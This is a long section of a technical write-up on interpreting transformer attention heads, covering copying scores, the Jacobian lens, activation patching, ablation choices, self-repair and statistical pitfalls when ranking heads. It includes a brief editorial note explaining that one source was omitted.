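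A large value piece can rank among the best aligned with every head without dominating what any of them reads, because the alignment score increases with the piece's size. Shared top-ranked pieces can therefore make heads look more alike than they are. In this layer, two pieces are in the top five for all six heads. One responds to punctuation and symbols, and the other separates function words from content words.

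### Jobs that several heads share

Comparing two heads works best when each has a single job, but *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. If two heads each do five unrelated jobs of equal size and share one, their OV cosine is only 0.2, even though they do that job identically.

Several heads can also share a job. The query and key pieces in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mostly have some weight in every head of the layer. The pair behind attention to text boundaries acts at different distances in different heads. Head 1.2 attends weakly, and only to very recent boundaries, while head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back. Comparing the two heads' QK matrices at a single offset could make them look unrelated, even though the same pieces contribute to both.

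Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of a more extreme case, attention-head superposition, in which a layer performs more jobs than it has heads. The researchers created five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern A_f and OV matrix W_f, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. The model learned how much of each feature to put into each head, using the same proportions for the patterns and the OV matrices.

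If feature f has proportions m_f = (m_1f, m_2f), the output of the two heads before the final nonlinearity is

Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f W_g

The terms with f = g are the intended jobs. The others are interference, in which one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's content. A feature with proportions (0.71, 0.71) gets half its strength from each head, and neither head's OV matrix matches the feature's own. The learned proportions formed a geometric arrangement similar to those in earlier toy models that store more features than they have dimensions.

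This happened when the OV matrices were sparse, with most entries zero, but tended not to happen when they were dense. The researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. An important difference from a real transformer is that the toy model mixes finished attention patterns, apparently with no softmax afterwards, so a mixed pattern could contain negative weights.

A smaller example shows how comparing heads one pair at a time can miss a shared job without any negative attention. Let P be the job of turning e1 into e3, and Q the job of turning e2 into e4. One head has the OV matrix P + Q and another has P − Q. Their OV cosine is 0, so they look unrelated. But if both attend to the same source with weight 0.5, their combined output is

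0.5 (P + Q) x + 0.5 (P − Q) x = P x

Together, the two heads do P, and Q cancels out. Their read and write similarities are both 1. This suggests a connection but isn't enough to identify their job, because heads that connect the same directions differently also score 1.

If the suspected job can be written as a matrix, it is better to test the heads as a group by fitting that matrix as a weighted sum of their OV matrices. In this example, each head alone accounts for half of the squared size of P, and together they account for all of it. By chance, the 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer would account for only about 12/768², or 0.002%, of the squared size of an unrelated matrix. The fit should allow only positive weights, because attention is never negative, and should include only heads that attend to the same sources in real text. Without these restrictions, the fit can find a combination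 that the model never produces.

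## Finding heads that relay a particular kind of content

Two heads can deliver equally large vectors even if one carries names and the other carries punctuation. To find the heads that relay a given kind of content, one has to express that content as directions in the residual stream and test what each OV matrix does to them. The oldest such test measures whether a head copies tokens.

### The copying score

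Elhage and colleagues combined a head's OV matrix with the model's embedding matrix W_E and unembedding matrix W_U:

C = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column of C stands for a token that the head attends to, and each row for a token whose logit changes. A head that copies raises the logit of the token it attends to, so C should have large positive entries on its diagonal. The copying score summarises C through its eigenvalues λ_k:

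copying score = Σ λ_k / Σ |λ_k|

A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and a negative one means some combination lowers them. The score runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator.

C has over 50,000 rows in GPT-2 small, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. If W_V and W_O are random and no direction dominates, the score averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 0.02.

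A high score is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, as a vocabulary of two tokens shows.

| C | Eigenvalues | Score | Effect of attending to a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | 2, 2 | 1 | Raises that token by 2 |
| [[0.01, 0], [0, 0.01]] | 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | Raises that token by 0.01 |
| [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 1, −1 | 0 | Raises the other token |
| [[3, 3], [0, 0]] | 3, 0 | 1 | Raises the first token, whichever the source |
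| [[1, 100], [0, 1]] | 1, 1 | 1 | For the second token, raises the first by 100 and itself by 1 |

The second head copies perfectly, but its output is tiny, so the copying score should be paired with a measure of size, such as the norm of the head's output relative to other heads in its layer. The fourth head has a large output that retains no information about the source, and neither the copying score nor the output's size reveals this.

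Subtracting each row's average removes the part of the head's output that is the same for every source token. This turns the fourth matrix into zeros and changes the last head's score from 1 to −1. The new score is more accurate because the first token's logit is far lower when the head attends to that token than when it attends to the other one. In a real model, the same correction is made by subtracting the average token embedding from every column of W_E.

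A few large eigenvalues can still determine the score. Suppose one of a head's 64 eigenvalues is 200 and the other 63 are −1. The score is (200 − 63)/(200 + 63) = 0.52, although the head suppresses its input along all but one of its eigenvectors. Without the largest eigenvalue, the score would be −1. Both scores are worth reporting, along with the number of positive eigenvalues.

Elhage and colleagues used the score as a working definition but were not confident that it was the best available summary. The score suited their small attention-only models, where token embeddings make up much of what a head reads. In the middle of a deep model, the residual stream contains a lot of information that W_E doesn't describe.

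### Heads that relay without copying

Some heads relay content faithfully but still score near zero. A head that attends to "France" and writes "Paris" maps one token to a different one, like the third matrix in the table. A previous-token head that acts by changing a later head's keys may also leave the logits almost unchanged.

For such heads, one can replace W_E and W_U with directions chosen for the job. Let v_j stand for item j at the source and r_i for item i in the form that the later component reads. Then

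T_ij = r_i^T W_OV v_j

is a small table with one row and one column per item. For a head that turns countries into capitals, v would stand for countries and r for capitals, and a large diagonal would again mean success. The researcher has to guess the transformation first, so a poor score may only mean a poor guess.

Related items usually share a component, so the problem of the dominant eigenvalue arises here too. In one model, 20 language directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.50. Suppose every pair had exactly that cosine and a head passed all of them on unchanged. The table would have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, with one eigenvalue of 10.5 and nineteen of 0.5. The large eigenvalue corresponds to the component the languages share. A head that kept only this component would relay that there is a language but not which one, and would still score 1. Subtracting the average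 direction before building the table prevents this.

### Directions for what a model could say

The language directions come from the Jacobian lens, a way of finding what a vector in the middle of a model tends to make the model say. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, credits the lens to Gurnee and colleagues. For each layer, it averages the derivative of the final stream vector with respect to that layer's vector:

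J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a vector by J, normalising the result and applying W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for token y is J^T u_y, where u_y is the token's row of W_U.

Measuring a head directly along u_y ignores what later layers do, and the lens addresses this. Suppose later layers turn e1 into e2, and e2 raises the logit of "Japanese". A head that writes e1 has a direct score of 0, but J^T e2 = e1, so the lens detects it. Leaving out J gives an older method, the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM.

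Averaging the derivative can hide effects, because the derivative depends on the text and the position. If a direction promotes a word at half of all positions and suppresses it equally at the other half, its average effect is zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* argues that the average mixes positions where the model does very different things, and that some of the derivatives are noisy. It therefore sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages within each cluster. The plain lens could miss a head that serves only one kind of position for the same reason.

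The size of J is also partly arbitrary. Mazaheri shows that one can rescale the stream by a different factor at each depth, compensate elsewhere, and leave every prediction unchanged. In a numerical check, doubling the stream from layer 20 upwards changed J at the layer below by a factor of 2, while no logit moved by more than 0.000014. So scores that depend on the length of J^T u_y aren't comparable between layers. Dividing each direction by its length avoids the problem.

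Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of vectors that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions. This set is not a subspace. The model in Mazaheri's main experiments has 248,320 tokens and a stream of only 5,120 dimensions, so the lens directions together could span the whole stream. If they do, the Projection Kernel would score every head as reading and writing the J-space in full. Testing whether a head favours J-space content therefore requires measuring how it handles particular directions.

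Mazaheri reports that Gurnee and colleagues found a subset of heads that relay J-space content between positions, and that removing them disrupted behaviour that depends on the relay. They chose the heads using the weights and removed them at every position. Mazaheri objects that this doesn't separate relaying from writing at the same position. The objection applies to any score built on the OV matrix alone, as with head 4.7 of GPT-2 small.

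### The same heads, a different question

Mazaheri's own experiments measure how much of one kind of content arrives at a position, and whether the amount depends on the task. The main model is Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of the 64 layers have ordinary attention heads. Each prompt contains a table that pairs four languages with letters, followed by a three-sentence passage in one of those languages. The prompt then asks one of several questions:

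- **Report:** which language the passage is in.
- **Flexible:** which letter corresponds to the language of the passage.
- **Control:** whether the passage contains a question mark.

Every version includes the table because the measured effect of the question on the lens grew by 26% when only the flexible prompts included it. The effect grew because only those prompts printed the name of the language.

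Mazaheri measured transport by replacing a component's output near the end of one prompt with its output from a donor prompt, which contained a passage in another language. Mazaheri used the lens three to five layers later to see how far the donor's language had risen in the ranking of all tokens. On the scale used here, one unit is a tenfold improvement in rank.

The effect was concentrated around layer 39. Substituting the whole stream there raised the donor's language by 1.91 units, at least 17 times as much as any substitution at the shallower depths tested. Substituting only the attention output raised it by 1.62, while substituting the output of the layer's MLP (which processes each position separately) lowered it by 0.40. Attention therefore seems to bring in most of the content, although the effects of separate substitutions needn't add up to their combined effect.

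This result depends heavily on the scale. Mazaheri's primary measure was percentile rank, which is a poor choice when the content is already near the top of the list, because first and twenty-fifth place differ by only 0.0001. On that scale, layer 39 had only 1.1 to 2.7 times the effect of the best shallower component, and the difference was not statistically clear.

The comparison between questions is the most useful result for judging weight-based scores. The attention output at layer 39 raised the donor's language by 1.61 units under the flexible question, but by only 0.10 under the control question. The OV matrices were the same in both cases, so no score computed from them alone could reflect the difference.

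The experiment shows where the content arrives, but it doesn't trace a route from a particular source position. Substituting the last twelve tokens of the passage moved almost nothing to the answer position. Mazaheri's explanation is that the language is evident throughout the passage, so replacing the end still leaves plenty of evidence.

### How far single heads can be trusted

In the language task, substituting the output of head 16 had the largest effect of any head in layer 39, at −0.0421 in percentile rank. Ranking heads by positive effect would leave it out and put head 15, which had an effect half as large in the opposite direction, first. Head 15 looked like the carrier because substituting its output alone had almost the same effect as substituting the whole attention output (0.0194 against 0.0193), but heads 13 and 14 each had about half that effect.

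These figures come from a single assignment of donors to prompts. To test how much the assignment matters, Mazaheri used a second task, in which the model tracks objects as they change places. He tested the same 42 components under four different assignments and applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons to each.

| Donor assignment | Significant components |
|---|---|
| First | 21 |
| Second | 19 |
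| Third | 15 |
| Fourth | 23 |
| All four | 14 |

A study with only one assignment of donors would have reported between 7% and 64% more components than were significant in all four. Twelve components were significant in only some assignments, and ten were individual heads in layer 39, with effects of only 0.001 to 0.005. The correction for multiple comparisons can't prevent this because it treats the assignment as fixed.

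Larger effects were more stable. The results held for whole layers of attention, the full stream, and head 15, which Mazaheri had singled out beforehand. Head 15's effect ranged from 0.0058 to 0.0094, about a fifth of the stream's. The instability is therefore a stronger reason to doubt long lists of weakly contributing heads than to doubt a strong head chosen in advance. Describing head 15 as the carrier of such content in general also seems unjustified, since it matched the whole attention output in one task but played a modest part in the other.

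Comparing the best head in one layer with the median head in others can also exaggerate how specialised that layer is. Mazaheri measured how much more attention each head gave the passage when the question required the passage's language. The largest shift in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median shift among 72 heads in three other layers. But shuffling the heads between layers still gave a ratio of 3.46 for a randomly chosen layer, because a maximum exceeds a median. In the original data, the ratio was 1.90 between medians and 1.16 between maximums. Head 15 ranked at about the 92nd percentile of the 72, so around six heads in the other layers shifted more.

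### Content that arrives but isn't used

A head may deliver readable content that has little influence on the answer. In 80 pairs of prompts from the language task, Mazaheri replaced the full stream at layer 39, the attention output, or head 15's part of that output with the donor prompt's version, then recorded the lens readout and which of the four letters the model chose. The donor's language corresponds to a particular wrong letter in the original prompt's table, so if the model switches to that letter, it has used the new language.

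| Substitution | Pairs in which the model switched to the predicted letter |
|---|---|
| Full stream | 29 |
| Attention output | 1 |
| Head 15 | 0 |

The lens readings were similar in all three cases, with the donor's language rising by 1.63 to 1.83 units. The predicted letter's lead over the other wrong letters differed more. It grew by 2.56 for the full stream, but by only 0.44 and 0.35 for the other two. Attention pushed the answer in the expected direction, but too weakly to change it.

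One possible reason is that the rest of the stream still held the original language when only the attention output changed. The test also covers only one model and one kind of content. Even so, components with nearly equal lens readings differed sevenfold in influence, so the lens reading should not be used as a measure of importance.

---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use the page for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researcher noted that the tool marked that paper "not to be used" at any address and asked you to confirm, but I found no confirmation. The section therefore omits gain and label preservation, the selection of broadcast heads with its rotated control, the ablation figures and the appendix measurements, and is shorter than the set length. Its description of that work comes from Mazaheri's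 paper. If you confirm that the page may be used, the missing parts can go after "Directions for what a model could say".

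## Testing a routing metric by intervention

If a routing metric measures something the model uses, changing a high-scoring head should affect the output more than changing a low-scoring one. To test this, a researcher scores every head, intervenes on each in turn, and compares the ranking by score with the ranking by effect on the output. The result depends on the intervention, the heads used for comparison, and the measure of behaviour.

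### What each intervention changes

| Intervention | What changes | What one learns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero | Whether the model needs anything the head writes, constants included |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average over reference texts | Whether the part that varies between texts matters |
| Resample ablation | The output becomes the head's output on another text | The same, but with another text's content in its place |
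| Blocking attention | One weight A_ij becomes zero | Whether the head needs to read source j at destination i |
| New values, same pattern | The values at some sources come from another text | Which content the head carries |
| New pattern, same values | The attention weights change | Whether it matters which sources the head selects |
| Path patching | One later head receives an altered version of an earlier head's output | Whether the later head uses that output |

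An ablation meant to remove one attention head can affect every head in the layer if it is applied at the wrong point. GPT-2 small joins the 64 numbers from each of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by the output weights. Zeroing a head's 64 entries before that multiplication removes the head, but zeroing 64 entries afterwards removes a slice of every head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in existing code and compared the two on a repeated-word copying task. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. A simple safeguard is to check that the other 704 entries are unchanged just before the vector is multiplied by the output weights.

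There are also two ways to block attention to a source, one after the softmax and one before it. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting the first to zero after the softmax leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing the first score before the softmax gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the head also delivers 2.5 times as much from the other two sources. Only the first method isolates one source's contribution, but it leaves weights that don't sum to 1, which the model never encountered in training.

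Path patching from head A to head B uses the original text and a counterfactual one, such as the same sentence with other names. In its strictest form, the researcher recomputes B's queries, keys or values using A's counterfactual output and every other component's original output, then puts B's new output into the original run and recomputes the later layers. A's altered output reaches only B, so this is the most direct test of a high Composition Score or PK. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) applies it to replacing a head's whole output, which affects every later component.

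*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) separates routes more coarsely. The researchers recorded all attention patterns in an intact run, then reused those patterns in a second run while ablating heads. The ablation could therefore affect later heads only through their values. The results were similar to those of ordinary ablation, which suggests that the ablated heads didn't matter mainly by changing where later heads attend.

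### A constant that looks essential

Suppose head A writes c = 4 on every prompt. Head B writes n = 2 when the right answer is "Mary" and n = −2 when it is "John". A later layer computes Mary's lead over John as

max(0, c + n − 2) − max(0, c − n − 2)

This is 4 on a "Mary" prompt and −4 on a "John" prompt, so the right answer always leads by 4.

| Intervention | Right answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
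| Zero ablation of A | 0 |
| Mean ablation of A | 4 |
| Zero or mean ablation of B | 0 |

Zero ablation makes heads A and B look equally important. Mean ablation correctly shows that A doesn't route content, because A's output contains no information about the text. The model still depends on A's constant output, because B's signal can't pass the later layer's threshold without it.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) relied on zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished its groups of heads. But a weak contrast may be the correct result if the groups differ mainly in the constants they write.

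Resample ablation can cause a different problem by inserting false information. On a "Mary" prompt, it may give B the value −2 from a "John" prompt, so the right answer trails by 4, whereas mean ablation would have produced a tie. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the damage from false or inconsistent information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, so they attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

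The comparison of methods covered the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
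|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

By this account, spoofing causes almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the median component. The counterfactual ranking isn't ground truth either, because the replacement still carries information that the two sentences share. Even so, whether a metric passes could depend on the ablation used to test it.

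Later work also found that results depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits had a small advantage on the range of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put these interventions on one scale. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer. A dose of 1 leaves a component's activation unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with its value on the other prompt. Suppose the activation is 6 on one prompt and 4 on the other. Setting it to the mean, 5, is a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5 for the first prompt, far beyond the −1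 of a full swap, and +5 for the second, which exaggerates the signal the researcher meant to remove.

### Separating selection from content

One can test what a head carries by changing its values while keeping its attention pattern fixed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this in Pythia models early in training, when the models briefly rank the repeated name above the correct one in the IOI task. At the first mention of the repeated name, they replaced the values of only the heads they had found to contribute to this error, using values from a sentence with a different name in that position. In the 160-million-parameter model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. The heads' contribution therefore tracks the name their values come from.

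The reverse intervention keeps the values and changes the pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces a head's pattern with uniform attention over all visible positions, which removes any selection based on content. This can also change how much the head writes. If a head normally puts 95% of its attention on a sink, uniform attention over 100 tokens raises the share on everything else from 5% to 99%. The head may then write a large vector of a kind that later layers have never received.

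Dahiya and Blondin use a narrower change, the passive split, to separate learned selection from dilution. When a name occurs twice, a fixed amount of attention has to cover both mentions, so copying from either one can weaken without any learned correction. Alternatively, the model may have learned to divide its attention between the mentions in a way that limits the harmful copying. They tested this as follows:

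1. Take a copying head's attention row at the final position from a donor sentence with the same name at the second mention but a different name at the first.
2. Use that row in the original sentence, leaving the values unchanged, and measure the effect on the answer.
3. Repeat with the total attention on the two mentions divided equally. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.3 and 0.3.
4. Subtract the effect in step 3 from the effect in step 2.

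They scored the answer as the correct name's logit minus the larger of the logits for the repeated name and an unrelated third name. A negative difference in step 4 would mean that the learned division protects more than an equal division.

The seven differences, from three model sizes at various stages of training, ranged from −0.009 to 0.019. Six were positive, whereas a learned correction would make them negative. Replacing the values changed the same measure by much more, from 0.21 to 0.97. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that their account doesn't need a learned correction in how the heads divide attention. They don't claim that the two divisions are equivalent, because some uncertainty intervals extend beyond their bound of 0.02. The widest runs from −0.025 to 0.053.

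The test keeps the total attention on the two mentions fixed, so it can't detect a head that helps the correct answer by attending less to both. It also has little power when the two values have similar effects. If each mention adds 4 to the repeated name's logit per unit of attention, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 add 2.4 in total, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.3. If the mentions instead add 4 and 1, the totals are 2.1 and 1.5. A small difference can therefore occur because the values have similar effects or because the head hasn't learned to route.

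### Comparing high scorers with matched heads

Researchers can test a score on a whole model by ablating each head separately and computing the rank correlation between the heads' scores and their ablation effects. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.08. A correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.44, assuming the heads are independent.

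The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty, especially when many share a template. Dahiya and Blondin resampled whole templates before resampling the items within them. For one effect of 0.180, this widened the interval from 0.110–0.248 to 0.004–0.362. Intervals for a correlation should be computed the same way, with the effects recomputed on each resampled set of prompts.

A correlation over all heads can also reflect depth alone, as in this example:

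| Head | Score | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first head | 1 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, second head | 2 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, first head | 3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, second head | 4 | 0.5 |

The rank correlation is 0.6 over the four heads but −1 within each layer. The highest-scoring head is in the more important layer, but it is the less important of the two heads there. One should therefore also report the average correlation within layers, and shuffle the scores within each layer to get a chance level.

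A separate test ablates the top scorers, the bottom scorers and random heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matches the random heads by layer, because the heads it selects are more common in late layers. For every layer with k selected heads, the control removes k others. This is impossible when a score selects more than half of a layer's heads, because too few others remain. If 60% are selected, at least a third of the heads in a control of the same size must also be in the selected set.

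Removing a high-scoring head might do damage only because its output vector is large. To rule this out as well, one can compare each high-scoring head with a low-scoring head from the same layer that has a similar output norm. If the score under test is the norm itself, matching on it would remove the difference one wants to measure.

Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets of heads, matched to the selected heads within each layer on six properties, including output norm, attention to each name and how strongly the head writes towards the repeated name. In the official 160-million-parameter model, replacing the outputs of the selected heads improved the right name's lead over the repeated name by 1.092, while the control sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the same selection procedure found heads that gave an improvement of 0.319, barely above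 the best control set's 0.316.

Huang's experiment produced a strong result but left much unresolved. He chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts, then measured their effects on another 100.

| Heads | Average loss of log-probability when ablated |
|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected heads. The ranking of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data, which shows that the measurement is repeatable but not that it measures routing. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is an induction head from the IOI circuit, although the task is to continue a repeated sequence. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of these heads may matter because of constants they write. He also tested whether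 the damage was greater for copying than for arithmetic, and the evidence weakened from p = 0.078 to p = 0.274 in a larger run.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested a routing score more directly, in small models trained to predict proof steps. For each of nine tasks, they took the ten heads with the highest routing scores and counted how many were among the 100 heads, out of 1,024, with the largest effects under mean ablation. Across the nine tasks, the total was 31 of 90 in a standard model and 46 of 90 in a model with most of its weights set to zero. Choosing heads at random would give about 9.

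The score therefore does much better than chance, but in the standard model most of the heads it selects are outside the top 100. Sheng and Fu also point out that the selected heads are concentrated in particular layers, which makes the chance figure of about 9 too low a baseline. Suppose one layer of 128 heads held 50 of the top 100, and all 90 selected heads came from that layer. Choosing 90 heads at random from the layer would then find about 35 of the top 100, more than the score found in the standard model.

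Some scores fail intervention tests outright. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked heads in Geneformer, a transformer for gene-expression data, by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Removing up to 50 of the top-ranked heads did not significantly reduce performance on the task tested, while removing random heads did. A high score therefore did not identify the heads the model needed for that task.

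### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating a head that routes useful content can have little effect if other heads compensate. Suppose two heads each contribute 3, and the right answer's lead equals the larger contribution rather than the sum. Removing either head leaves the lead at 3, and removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one head at a time would make both look useless. Kadem and Zheng describe this as a general limit on judging components one at a time.

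The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit compensate in this way. A routing metric could therefore be accurate for a name mover even if removing that head changes little. It could also be accurate if it gives a backup head a low score on intact runs and a high score after the name movers are removed.

Rushing and Nanda measured such compensation, known as self-repair, on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

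self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Part of it needs no backup head. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If the divisor falls from S to S′, the logit changes by

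(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, and ablating the head removes a direct contribution of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may explain 30% of self-repair. Under zero ablation, the rescaling can even raise the correct logit when the removed head had been increasing it.

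Ahmad and colleagues argue that the rest is mostly not a reaction to damage. In their account, a later component has a fixed coefficient that relates its contribution to the strength of an earlier signal:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

Suppose a component's own part is 0.5 and its γ is −1.5. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the component contributes −1.0 and works against the answer. With the signal removed, the dose is 0 and the component contributes 0.5. Its γ hasn't changed, but it looks like a backup that has just switched on. The paper calls a component with negative γ a counterweight.

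The negative name movers in the IOI circuit illustrate the idea. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. Suppose the name movers add 3 to Mary's lead and the negative name movers subtract a third of whatever the name movers add. Their combined contribution is 3 − 1 = 2. Removing the name movers reduces it to 0, so the measured effect is 2, although they contributed 3 directly. The difference of 1 is self-repair, and it comes entirely from suppression that was already present.

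Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted those at two intermediate doses fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

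This is good evidence that some apparent backup is already at work in the intact model, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. The researchers selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, they studied mainly one task, and three of the ten IOI heads didn't follow the rule. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. However, they mostly swapped signals instead of deleting them, and swapping needn't shorten the residual stream.

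The practical remedy when testing a metric is to report both a head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it. If the direct contribution is large but the ablation effect is small, one can ablate the head together with its suspected backups, or hold later components at their original outputs. A small ablation effect counts against the metric only if the head remains unimportant in these tests.

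### Opposing heads and narrow measures

Ablating several high-scoring heads together can hide their effects. If a name mover adds 2 to Mary's lead and a negative name mover subtracts 2, removing both leaves the lead unchanged, even though each head affects it. Sheng and Fu saw a related problem when they removed the 10,000 connections with the largest absolute attribution scores. In 2 of 18 cases, the model's loss went down. A metric of how much a head routes should therefore be compared with the absolute size of each head's effect, while a metric of how much a head supports an answer should be compared with the signed effect.

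A study can also miss a head's effect because of how it measures behaviour. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic ones. Accuracy on arithmetic couldn't fall, and accuracy on copying wouldn't reflect a loss of confidence too small to change the top choice. The log-probability of the right answer can register changes in both tasks. If a study has to use accuracy, it can choose problems of medium difficulty, as *Thought Anchors* does by keeping only those that the intact model solves 10% to 90% of the time.

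Dahiya and Blondin give an example from a fully trained model with a billion parameters. Replacing the output of the model's main suppressing head with an average cut the right name's lead from 3.23 to 1.63. The model still preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, so the head would have seemed hardly to matter if they had measured only accuracy.

The lead between two names misses heads that raise both names equally. If a head raises the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 2, removing it leaves their difference unchanged, even though the model may now prefer "the" to either name. Measuring the log-probability of "Mary" over the whole vocabulary would reveal this head, while the lead isolates the heads that choose between the two names. Reporting both measures helps distinguish a head that routes names in general from one that routes the right name.
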